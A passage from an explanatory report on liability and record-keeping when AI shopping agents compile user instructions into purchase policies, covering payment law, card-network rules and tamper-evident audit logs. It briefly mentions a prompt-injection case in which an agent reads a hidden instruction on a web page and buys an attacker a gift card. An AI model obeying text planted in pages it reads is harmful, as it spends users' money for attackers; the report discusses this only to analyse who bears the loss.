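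Goodwin notes that a credit card holder may also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The second ground is difficult to use here because the seller agreed to supply two back-row tickets and did so. The buyer's agreement with the agent provider was not part of that order.

### Consent under EU and UK payment law

Under PSD2, the EU's current payment directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form that she and her payment provider had agreed. If she didn't, the provider normally has to refund her. The UK kept the same approach after leaving the EU, and Chargeflow notes that UK law also lets someone else start a payment for the payer. This leaves open whether a particular purchase by an agent fell within the consent she gave.

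The "agreed form" favours the compiled policy. If the buyer and her bank agreed that a fingerprint on a mandate counts as consent, the bank will look for the fingerprint and the mandate. Her message was not in the agreed form, and the bank has probably never seen it. She could still argue that she consented only to seats near the stage, but she would be relying on a record outside the procedure she accepted.

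PSD2 also lets a payer reclaim a payment made through the seller if she authorised it without fixing the exact amount and the amount was higher than she could reasonably have expected. A buyer who set only a ceiling might be able to use this rule to dispute the price, but not the choice of seats.

A replacement for PSD2 was close to adoption in late 2026. EU negotiators agreed on it in November 2025, and PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) says the final compromise texts were published in April 2026. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected the regulation to be published in the Official Journal in the second half of the year. According to Finologee, most of it will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2 still governs tickets an agent buys today.

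The reform mainly targets fraud. If a fraudster starts or changes a payment, the new rules will treat it as unauthorised and make the payment provider liable for the full amount, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. That could help a user whose agent read a hidden instruction on a web page and bought the attacker a gift card, if a court accepted that planting the text changed the payment. The protection wouldn't cover purchase B, because an accidental compiler error involves no fraudster.

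The UK may also change its rules on consent and liability. HM Treasury asked in July 2026 whether AI agents make such changes necessary. The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no published response as of November 16.

### The EU's proposed rules for shopping agents

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would include rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty new duties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states haven't taken positions yet. The rules would apply 12 months after a final version took effect.

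Under Article 26, as Chargeflow summarises it, the consumer would choose one of three settings when she first used an agent. The agent could ask her to confirm every contract, ask her to confirm only some according to criteria such as a maximum price, or buy without asking. If the seller paid the provider for proposing the deal, the provider would have to disclose that and get her confirmation, whichever setting she chose. She would keep her consumer rights even if she let the agent buy without asking.

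The first setting might have prevented the mistake, since a screen asking the ticket buyer to confirm the purchase could have shown her that the seats were in the back row. The other two settings would again depend on the compiler. It could easily turn a maximum price into a trigger for approval, but an instruction to "check with me if the seats aren't great" is as hard to compile as the original request.

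The proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) do not settle whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

### Card-network rules

Card networks have a dispute system separate from these laws. The cardholder's bank can take a payment back from the seller's bank, which is called a chargeback. The seller can then contest it with evidence.

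Visa published a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Chargeflow describes the version in Visa's October 24 rulebook:

- The platform must verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent before it acts on payment instructions, and those instructions must have an expiry date.
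- The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder defined.
- The platform must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.
- The cardholder is responsible for any action the platform takes.
- Visa may disqualify a platform.

The second rule raises the question of which record governs. The ticket buyer specified "close to the main stage", and the compiler specified the seller. If her criteria are the ones she typed, the agent broke the rule twice, by ignoring the stage and by adding a seller. If they are the constraints on the screen she approved, the agent followed the rule. A breach might lead Visa to act against the platform, but it wouldn't necessarily get her a refund, because the fourth rule makes her responsible for what the platform did.

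Visa didn't create a separate dispute procedure for agents. Mastercard's published rules call for clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow says the rules don't state who is liable. The newsletter TinyFish finds no public dispute code for agent purchases in either network's current guides. It adds that Visa's rules preserve what the agent processed but not the reasoning behind it.

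A complaint about purchase B therefore has to fit a category that the networks designed for people. Chargeflow places the wrong-product dispute somewhere between "not as described" and buyer's remorse. A buyer can win a chargeback for a product that was "not as described", but usually not for buyer's remorse. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, how sellers, card issuers and agent platforms split liability is largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud. Worldpay processes payments for sellers, so it has an interest in how the networks settle this, but no published network rule contradicts its account.

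### What banks and agent providers put in their terms

Visa's rulebook binds the businesses in its network but not cardholders, so a bank that wants to hold a customer responsible for an agent needs support from its own terms or from the law. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has begun telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Such a notice can clarify who bears a loss when the law doesn't settle the question, but a bank can't use its terms to remove a right that Regulation E gives the customer.

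JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given the agents their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, and it avoids part of the problem by having users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID, according to Chargeflow. That check would have given the buyer in purchase B a last chance to refuse, but only if the screen showed where the seats were. OpenAI also plans to offer spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would again let an agent buy unattended under compiled rules.

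The terms between the user and the agent provider may matter more than any of this. Software companies commonly make no promise about results and cap the damages they will pay. If a provider limited its liability to the fees a user had paid in the past year, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $360, and someone with a free account could recover nothing. Consumer law may override an unfair term, particularly in the EU.

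US regulators could also take an interest. In informal remarks at an event in September 2026, which do not have the force of a rule, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. He added that audit trails show what really happened. In purchase B, that would depend on which trail the company had kept, because the policy log shows nothing wrong with the transaction.

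### Purchase B in a US card dispute

Suppose the ticket buyer paid by credit card. She has to report a billing error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, and the card issuer then has up to two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve it. If the concert is six months away, the deadline for reporting an error will pass before she can see how bad the view is.

| Step | What the adjudicator asks | Record needed | Likely result |
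|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Did the agent have actual, implied or apparent authority, and did she benefit? | Proof that she gave the agent access, and her approval of the mandate | Authorised |
| Goods not delivered as agreed | Did the seller supply what the order described? | The order and the tickets | The seller wins |
| Chargeback for goods "not as described" | Did the seller misdescribe the seats? | The seller's listing and the order confirmation | The seller wins |
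| Claim against the agent provider | Did the provider do what it had agreed to do for her? | The instruction, the compiled policy and the provider's terms | Her best claim, with no settled rule |

Her strongest argument in the first step is that "close to the main stage" limited the agent's authority. If the law treated the agent like a human assistant, she could use that limit to show that it lacked actual authority. Under Regulation Z, she would also have to show that it lacked apparent authority, but the seller has a mandate that she approved. The issuer could also argue that she benefited from the purchase, since the back-row seats still admit two people to the concert.

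The first three steps don't require the shopper's original instruction. The bank may not even have the compiled policy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Only the last step, a claim outside the card system against the company that holds the instruction, requires it.

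She would be slightly worse off with a debit card, because Regulation E has no equivalent of the "as agreed" claim. She could still ask for a chargeback under the card network's rules.

### The same tickets bought in the EU

Now suppose she lives in Lyon, uses a French card and pays the same figures in euros.

| Step | What the adjudicator asks | Record needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for an unauthorised payment | Did she consent in the form she had agreed with her bank? | The bank's authentication record and the mandate | Authorised |
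| Refund for an unexpected amount | Was the charge higher than she could reasonably expect? | The cap and the amount paid | No refund, because €360 is below €1,000 |
| Claim against the seller | Do the tickets match the order, and can she cancel? | The order, the tickets and the date of the concert | The seller wins |
| Chargeback | Did the seller misdescribe the seats? | The seller's listing and the order confirmation | The seller wins |
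| Claim against the agent provider | Did the service work as the provider had promised? | The instruction, the compiled policy and the provider's terms | Her best claim, with damages left to national law |

EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so if the agent had bought her the wrong shoes, she could have returned them without any argument about records. But that right doesn't cover leisure services on a fixed date, so it doesn't apply to her concert tickets.

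She has a better case against the provider. When a digital service doesn't work as it should, EU law lets the consumer insist on a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract. But these remedies cover only the agent service. To recover the €360 she spent on tickets, she would need damages under French law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that the Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025.

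If the European Law Institute's model rules were law, she could go to the seller first and argue under Article 22 that purchase B didn't bind her. The adjudicator would then need her message much earlier, to decide what she could reasonably expect. The seller would also want to see the message, because her argument would rely on a request the seller had never received.

She has no payment to dispute for Purchase C on either side of the Atlantic, because the policy blocked it and no money left her account. If she then pays more for similar seats, that payment is authorised and correct, and the seats are as the seller described them. Only the agent provider could owe her the difference, and she would need both her message and a record of the refusal to show why it did.

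## Storing the user's words so that they can be tied to the policy

The ticket buyer's best claim over purchase B, the back-row pair, depends on a message that the agent provider normally holds. She might have a screenshot, but the provider can say she edited it, and she can say the same about the provider's copy. Neither copy shows which policy the compiler made from her message. Better evidence would preserve her words, tie them to the policy and let an outsider detect any later change.

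### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct a compilation

| Item to keep | What a reviewer can't settle without it |
|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | Whether the policy left out the stage |
| Earlier messages and attachments | What phrases like "my size" or "like last month" referred to |
| The restatement | Whether the agent told her how it had understood her |
| Her edits and approval | Whether the seller limit came from the compiler or from her |
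| The compiled policy | Which rules the checking software applied |
| The tool schema (the tools and fields available to the compiler) | Whether the compiler overlooked the stage or had no field for it |
| The compiler's model and prompt version | Which other users the same fault affected |
| The time of each item | Whether the policy existed before the purchase |

Some of these gaps can change who wins. If the buyer chose the seller herself on the approval screen, she has no complaint about purchase C, the good seats that the policy blocked, but a record without her edits can't show whether she did. A missing tool schema matters more for the repair, because the schema shows whether the provider needs to add a field for seats or fix a compiler that ignored an existing one.

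The provider should keep the policy as well as the saved message, because running the compiler again on the message may not reproduce the same policy. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, and the provider may have replaced the model or its prompt since the purchase. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had four models extract security rules from the design documents of two company applications, then compared the results with rules written by security engineers. For a human-resources application, OpenAI's o1 found 53.3% of the engineers' rules and Claude 3.5 found 4.4%. Both models are now old, and current ones should find more, but a rerun on a different model could still produce a policy that the buyer never saw.

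The provider therefore has to keep the original output. Reruns are still useful for diagnosis. If the compiler drops the stage in nine out of ten reruns, the fault probably affects many users, whereas if it drops the stage in only one, this buyer was probably unlucky.

### A signed record, step by step

A *commitment* is a salted hash that fixes a text at a given time without revealing it. The *salt* is a random value that the software adds to the text before hashing. Whoever keeps the text and the salt can disclose both later, and anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the commitment.

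A provider could build the record like this:

1. Put the user's messages in one file, character for character and in order, with the sender and time of each. Include the agent's questions and a hash of each attachment.
2. Generate a random salt of at least 128 bits, join it to the file and hash the result. This is the commitment to the instruction.
3. Commit to the restatement and the compiled policy in the same way, each with its own salt.
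4. Write a short record that contains the three commitments, a hash of the tool schema, the compiler's model and prompt version, any edits the user made, how she approved, and the time.
5. Have the user's device and the provider both sign the whole record.
6. Send the signed record to someone outside the provider before the agent can buy anything. The texts and salts stay behind.
7. If the user changes her request, create a new record that also contains a hash of the previous one.

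Even a trivial change to the text changes its hash. For example, a database might replace the curly apostrophe in "don't" with a straight one. The software should therefore store the user's text exactly as it arrived. Structured data needs a fixed layout for the same reason. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), a proposed protocol for transactions between agents, sets one format for dates and requires software to write out empty fields before it signs or hashes a mandate. Each delegated mandate also includes its parent's hash, as in step 7.

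Step 5 requires one signature over everything because, with separate signatures, the provider could pair the buyer's message with a policy from another day and each signature would still verify. It also matters who signs. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers an agent that passes work to a "child" agent run by another organisation. If an attacker steals the child's key, a commitment signed only by the child no longer proves that the parent delegated the work, but the parent's own signature over the complete description of the handover still does. In the ticket example the buyer delegates, so her signature is stronger evidence of the delegation than the provider's.

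### Why a short instruction needs a salt

A hash can't be reversed, but an outsider can guess the text, hash the guess and look for a match. Requests for concert tickets are easy to guess. Combining 10 quantities, 40 price caps, 100 ways of describing the seats and 1,000 sentence patterns gives 40 million sentences. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft for a common agent log format, estimates that ordinary hardware needs about 0.01 milliseconds to hash one log record. At that speed, hashing all 40 million sentences would take less than seven minutes. A 128-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses needed for each sentence by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

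Sharif's own format bans raw input from the log and provides for an unsalted SHA-256 hash of the input instead. One sample value in the draft begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". Anyone who recognizes that hash can tell what the input was.

AP2 guards against the same attack on orders. A Payment Mandate contains a hash of the seller's signed order. AP2 requires the seller to use a type of signature that comes out differently each time, which has much the same effect as a salt. Otherwise, someone with a list of likely orders could hash each one until one matched.

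### The ticket request as a record

Suppose the buyer sends her request at 9:00 and approves the policy at 9:02. At 9:20 she asks for a third ticket, for her brother, and she approves a revised policy at 9:22. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, while a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

| Field | Record 1 (9:02) | Record 2 (9:22) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and context | 7c1e | d850 |
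| Restatement | 40b9 | 8e27 |
| Compiled policy | a3f2 | 5b04 |
| Tool schema | 91cc | 91cc |
| Compiler | Model X, prompt version 14 | Model X, prompt version 14 |
| Approval | Fingerprint, no edits | Fingerprint, no edits |
| Hash of previous record | None | e66d |

The tool schema isn't private, so it has no salt, and the matching hashes show that the schema stayed the same.

Suppose the provider later gives an adjudicator a copy of the first conversation in which "close to the main stage" has become "close to the main entrance". The adjudicator joins the salt to this file, hashes the result and gets 2b96 instead of 7c1e. The provider can't realistically find another salt that makes the false text match. If the provider writes 2b96 into Record 1, the buyer's signature no longer verifies, and Record 1 no longer hashes to e66d, the value stored in Record 2.

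This protection would be much weaker if the provider were the only signer and kept the only copies, because it could change the message, rebuild both records and sign them again. An outside copy from 9:02 prevents that. It also shows when the record was made, so the provider can't write a convenient one after the complaint arrives and backdate it. Sharif suggests getting a signed timestamp from an independent authority, and estimates that this takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Hashing and signing a record take about 2 milliseconds, so few users would notice either delay.

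### What the signatures leave open

The record proves that nobody has altered the text since 9:02, but not that the text was complete then. If the provider's software had dropped the phrase about the stage before it hashed the file, every check would still pass. The buyer could catch this if her own device displayed the file and calculated the commitment. Numbering the messages would expose one that went missing later, but not one that never entered the file.

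The signatures also don't show that the policy is faithful to the request. Record 1 ties a request for seats near the stage to a policy that allows any seats, yet it verifies. The record is useful because the provider can't later deny that the policy came from that request, but someone still has to compare the two to see whether they match.

The provider's software may also still label text planted on a web page as the user's words, and a thief who has unlocked the buyer's phone can still sign the record.

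### Linking each rule to the words behind it

Comparing the policy with the request is easier if each rule points to the passage it came from. AWS's policy generator provides these passages, but only for seven days.

*Policy-as-Prompt* includes the user's words in the compiled result. A model reads an application's design documents and returns a tree of rules that follows their headings. For each rule, it must copy the exact source text and choose one of four labels: inputs to accept, inputs to reject, correct outputs or forbidden outputs. Another AI agent checks the rules. The system then attaches examples from the same documents, again with their exact source, and its prompt forbids the model to invent any. Software turns the tree into instructions for a language model that judges the agent's inputs and outputs, and security engineers review those instructions before use.

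For the ticket request, the links could look like this:

| Passage | Word numbers | Linked rule |
|---|---|---|
| "buy 2 tickets to this concert" | 1–6 | Two tickets for that date, in any seats |
| "as soon as they become available" | 7–12 | None |
| "make sure we're close to the main stage" | 13–20 | None |
| "but don't spend more than $1000" | 21–26 | A total of no more than $1,000 |
| None | None | One named seller |

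Software can find both faults without interpreting the request. Words 7 to 20, more than half of the message, aren't tied to any rule, and the seller rule was added without any words to support it. A provider could mark both on the approval screen, so the buyer would see that the stage was missing.

Some unmatched passages are not errors. For example, "as soon as they become available" specifies when the agent should act, but a policy that only permits or blocks purchases can't make the agent act promptly. The buyer or a reviewer would need to separate such passages from real omissions, which is quick for 26 words but slow for a 40-page design document.

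A link also doesn't show that the compiler interpreted the passage correctly. The telecom rule that Yu and colleagues' compiler reversed could have been linked correctly to the clause it contradicted. A model might also link the seller rule to "this concert" because it is required to cite something. Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the original, but a reader has to judge whether the passage supports the rule.

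Kholkar and Ahuja write that their system provides complete provenance. That claim is reasonable if it means every rule in the tree has a source, but their best model missed nearly half of the engineers' rules for the human-resources application. On documents for a security operations centre, it found only 19.4%. The prompt also requires the model to omit any instruction that doesn't clearly fit one of the four labels. Unlike AgentCore's authoring tool, it doesn't require a list of what the model left out, so a reviewer would have to compare the tree with the documents to find the gaps.

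The human review can also break links. Engineers may edit the final instructions without changing the tree, so the source links no longer match the deployed policy. The provider should therefore recreate the links after the last edit, or at least record the edit.

The record also needs to include the name of the language model that enforces the policy. With the human-resources rules, GPT-4o classified 73% of test inputs correctly, while the much smaller Gemma-1B classified 40% correctly. The same policy could therefore block a request on one model and let it through on another.

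### What agent software logs today

Many developers monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for reporting what a program is doing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the details to log when a program calls a language model. The number of tokens in the prompt is "Recommended", but the chat history given to the model is "Opt-In". A developer who accepts the defaults could therefore learn that a prompt was 100 tokens long but not what it contained.

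This default suits the usual purpose of such logs, which is to help engineers find out why an agent is slow or expensive. They don't need the user's words for that, and leaving the words out protects privacy. But with this default, an agent provider has to decide in advance to keep the user's words as evidence.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells existing tools to keep producing their current version unless the developer switches on the latest one, so two agents may log the same conversation in different formats. A forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, describes one such mismatch. The Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, uses its own field names for the prompt messages,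 the response and the tools offered to the model, so other companies' monitoring tools need custom adapters to extract this data.

Even a full log may be poor evidence if its owner can edit it. *Right to History* (2026) reviewed several agent frameworks in February and found none that produced a lasting record that outsiders could verify. LangGraph can pause an agent for human approval, but the pause leaves no verifiable history. In OpenAI's toolkit, a yes-or-no setting determines whether approval is needed. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, argues that logs of agents' tool calls lack evidentiary value. Racioppi proposes a gateway that keeps a chained log and checks each call against a signed mandate, modelled on the way civil law lets one person authorise another to act. The paper outlines a plan to measure the gateway's speed and the completeness of its log.

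### Proposed formats for audit trails and delegation

Three Internet-Drafts would standardise better records. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed file for a whole conversation. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how records from users, agents and outside services could fit together. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) would have the user sign an authorisation and publish it to an append-only log before the agent starts. The research paper *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that must store evidence before it carries out an action.

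| Proposal | The user's request | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | An optional, unsalted hash | A reference to the policy version |
| Birkholz and colleagues | The full messages | No entry type of its own |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Prompts and approvals, or a hash of them | Scope and constraints |
| Nelson | A hash of the operator's instructions, not the user's | Scope and time window |
| Baur | Not among the mandate's fields | Permitted actions |
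| *Bounded Agents* | Not among the listed fields | Scope and policy version |

Most of these formats document the policy better than the request. Sharif's sample log follows a £500 transfer through six records. The approval record names the policy, "payment-policy-v3.2", and the model that made the decision, but has no hash of any input. The only input hash in the sample is in a sanctions check, and it is the hash of "test". Sharif's format does let operators keep the raw text in a separate system, linked by record number.

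Baur's protocol lets a language model help detect what the user wants but forbids it to issue a mandate. The model's interpretation may still shape what the user signs. Receipts under the protocol list the kinds of data that agents exchanged but never the data itself, so an adjudicator could learn that an agent had disclosed somebody's name, but not whose.

Birkholz and colleagues come closest to preserving the instruction. Their file has entries for user messages, model responses, tool calls, tool results, system events and any available reasoning, each with a time. It can label a contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, which would help separate the buyer's words from the agent's restatement. One use they list is detecting differences between intended and actual behaviour. A developer could store the compiled policy as a tool result or a system event, but other companies' software wouldn't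 be designed to look for it there. Another draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, would wrap such a record in a container that also carries the files the agent changed and supports redaction.

The NIST standards these authors rely on don't settle what to keep. In the February version of their draft, Birkholz and colleagues compare the parts of their record with seven sets of rules, including the one for US government cloud services, which uses NIST's catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53). They match NIST controls to timestamps, the content of audit records and protection against tampering, but none to the text of messages. An operator could therefore satisfy all the controls they list with a log that contains no prompts.

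Payment guidance is more helpful. Birkholz and colleagues quote the card industry's security council as advising that logs should, where possible, be "sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process". A shopping agent that followed this advice would keep the buyer's sentence. Birkholz and colleagues also match message text to a provision of the EU AI Act, but that provision covers biometric identification, so it wouldn't apply to her ticket purchase.

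Kühlewind and Birkholz address the missing instruction most directly. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault. Their draft gives every record a shared identifier, so an auditor can trace the ticket back to her request.

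In the draft's design, the auditor checks the agent's behaviour against both "the User's intent" and the authorisation in force, with neither ranked above the other. The draft's four record types cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes of authority, but not the compiler's work. An auditor would therefore see the request and the resulting limits but not the tool schema or the compiler's version. A provider could fill that gap with a record like the one in the ticket example.

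### Adding a commitment to an AP2 mandate

Developers could include a commitment to the instruction without waiting for a new version of AP2. The simplest way would be to add a property to the open Checkout Mandate. The trusted surface would display the buyer's request beside the constraints, calculate the commitment and include it in what she signs. AP2 mandates already hide some of their contents behind salted hashes, so the software has most of the code it would need.

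The seller would then hold a commitment to a message it had never read. If purchase B led to a dispute, the buyer could give the adjudicator her message and the salt, and the adjudicator could check them against the seller's copy of the mandate without the provider's cooperation. The payment companies could help confirm the seller's copy, because the open Payment Mandate contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. The seller could still argue that it had seen only the policy.

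AP2's formal extension point for constraints is a worse fit. Every constraint needs an evaluation algorithm, and since no seller can evaluate "close to the main stage", a constraint containing the user's words would have to pass every order. Sellers that didn't yet support it would have to reject the mandate, and the buyer might lose her tickets because of a field included only for disputes.

AP2 also does not specify the contents of the seller's signed order, so a seller could put the commitment there. But in an unattended purchase, the seller creates the order after the buyer has left, so the order would show which commitment the agent supplied then, not which words the buyer had seen when she approved the policy.

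### Who should hold the text

A provider that holds the only copy of a damaging message has a reason to lose it. If the provider can't produce a message it should have kept, an adjudicator can accept the user's account of it, but only if the adjudicator knows the message existed. A commitment to the message, held outside the provider, proves that it did.

Several of the proposals require an outside party to keep the records. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, points out that an operator can change the logs it controls, and proposes that independent parties hold the evidence records. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, describes an append-only log of events such as an agent's creation or the withdrawal of its credentials, so that the "audited party cannot forge own trail". Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly say that an agent's records of itself can be useful for monitoring but can't by themselves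 prove to an outsider what happened. They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which agents send records to each other's stores, though this requires more trust in the companies that run them.

An outside custodian doesn't need to hold the conversation itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes putting commitments to agents' messages, tool calls and human approvals on a blockchain and keeping the content elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise want formats that let a public log hold only a hash. They warn that even a hash reveals when an interaction took place, so a log with many entries could disclose when somebody shops.

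The text itself is safest in two places, on the buyer's device and with the provider. The device can keep her messages with their salts, so she can prove her request even if the provider deletes its copy. The provider should keep a copy too, because her phone might break or she might delete a message that hurts her case. Either copy can be checked against the commitment to see whether the text is genuine.

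This arrangement fails if the custodian and the provider collude from the start. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle operators who collude across every role, or an outside service that refuses to record what happened. A payment network is a plausible custodian for a shopping agent's commitments because it already receives a mandate for each purchase and doesn't run the compiler. But it would receive nothing for purchase C, because the policy stopped the agent before any payment began. To cover blocked purchases, the commitment has to reach the custodian when the buyer approves the policy.

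## How long the words are kept and who may read them

A commitment can prove that a message is genuine only while somebody still has the message and its salt. The ticket buyer may not need her message for months, because she won't see how far away the stage is until the night of the concert. But the longer the agent provider keeps the message, the more time a thief, a curious employee or a stranger's lawyer has to obtain it.

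People tell agents many personal details in passing. The hotel guest mentioned that she can't manage stairs, and a ticket buyer might say that her mother has just finished chemotherapy or that she is short of money until payday. A compiled policy leaves most of this out, so it is much safer to keep than the original instruction. AP2 lists the content of prompts among the sensitive information it is designed to protect.

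The provider also has to choose a retention period before it knows which purchases will be disputed. If one purchase in 200 were disputed, a provider with a million purchases would need 5,000 of the conversations and would store another 995,000 that nobody consulted.

### Log retention under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). The system's provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly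 on data protection, can override both minimums.

None of these articles expressly requires anyone to keep the instruction. Article 12 says what the logs are for but leaves most of their contents unspecified. It mentions input data only for certain biometric systems, and then only the input that produced a match. A log of the policy, the action and the result could plausibly comply. A regulator might reply that some risks can't be identified without the user's words, but the article doesn't say so explicitly.

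The rules don't apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

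The fields of use include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that buys concert tickets probably wouldn't, so the ticket agent's provider would have no logging duty under these articles.

### What the GDPR permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers the ticket agent whether or not it is high-risk. Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, hold only the data needed for those purposes, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The article does not specify a number of days, but the company must be able to show that it complies.

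Resolving disputes is a specific purpose that a provider can state in advance. It justifies keeping the messages about the tickets, but hardly a chat about a rash from the same afternoon. Using the ticket messages for advertising would need a separate justification.

A user can ask for erasure under the GDPR's Article 17, but the company may refuse as far as it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. The exception doesn't require the company to keep the data. A provider can easily rely on it after receiving a complaint about purchase B, the back-row pair, but has a much weaker case if it keeps every conversation forever because anybody might sue.

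Two other rights help the user keep her evidence:

- **Article 18:** If the provider no longer needs her messages but she needs them for a claim, she can require it to go on storing them and to do little else with them.
- **Article 20:** She can obtain the data she provided in a machine-readable format, if the provider processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

Her messages fit Article 20 well, but the compiled policy fits less clearly because the compiler produced it. EU law therefore gives her a practical way to obtain the record that an AP2 mandate omits, as long as she asks before the provider deletes it.

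Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. The provider should add any correction beside the original message, because overwriting the message would break the commitment and lose what she typed. She might argue that "any seats" is an incomplete record of her wishes and add a statement about the stage, though a court could find that argument weak.

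The GDPR may soon change, and the outcome could affect custodians that hold only commitments. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. For now, a cautious custodian would treat a commitment attached to a named person's mandate as personal data.

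### Client orders in finance

Investment firms have handled the same problem for decades. A client says what she wants, someone turns it into an order with a price and a quantity, and the order may not match what she said. EU law requires firms to keep records of both.

Article 16 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, requires firms to record phone calls and electronic communications about client orders, in addition to keeping records of their transactions (*Article 16 organisational requirements*, from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator). They must also record conversations that were meant to lead to a trade but didn't, the equivalent of purchase C, the good seats that the policy blocked. Firms keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks, and must give the client a copy on request. A complicated investigation is one reason for the longer period, according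 to ESMA's 2016 answer on retention, *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications*.

ESMA's *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2017) supports recording because it shows the intention behind a trade, which is otherwise hard to establish, and helps settle disputes over the trade's terms, sometimes as the only evidence. A recital to MiFID II, which Better Regulation quotes, adds that the records should prove the terms of an order and whether the trade matched them. For a shopping agent, that would mean checking the purchase against the instruction.

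Legislators also considered privacy. The same recital, reproduced in the *Record Keeping Scoping Chart*, describes recording as compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and justified by investor protection, market surveillance and legal certainty. ESMA's answer gives no figures or examples of recordings that corrected an order record, so the case for recording rests on regulators' judgment.

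Several details would suit an agent provider:

- Firms should record a relevant conversation from start to end, because nobody can tell at the outset whether it will lead to a trade (Better Regulation's *Do relevant telephone conversations and electronic communications need to be recorded*).
- The client's right to a copy includes the firm's internal communications about her order, as ESMA's 2016 answer on internal communications, *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications*, explains. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be the compiler's output and any notes it made.
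- Under Article 76 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, the storage format must prevent anyone from altering or deleting the original. Firms must also check samples of their records, including conversations, in proportion to the risk.

American rules rely more on the broker's own record. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker to write a memorandum of each order, usually called an order ticket, whether or not the order goes through. The ticket must show the terms, any changes and the time the broker received the order. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep tickets and written communications about the firm's business for three years.

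| How the client gives the order | EU investment firm keeps | US stockbroker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| By phone | The recording and the order record | The order ticket; there is no general duty to record calls |
| By email or chat | The messages and the order record | The messages and the order ticket |
| In person | Written notes and the order record | The order ticket |

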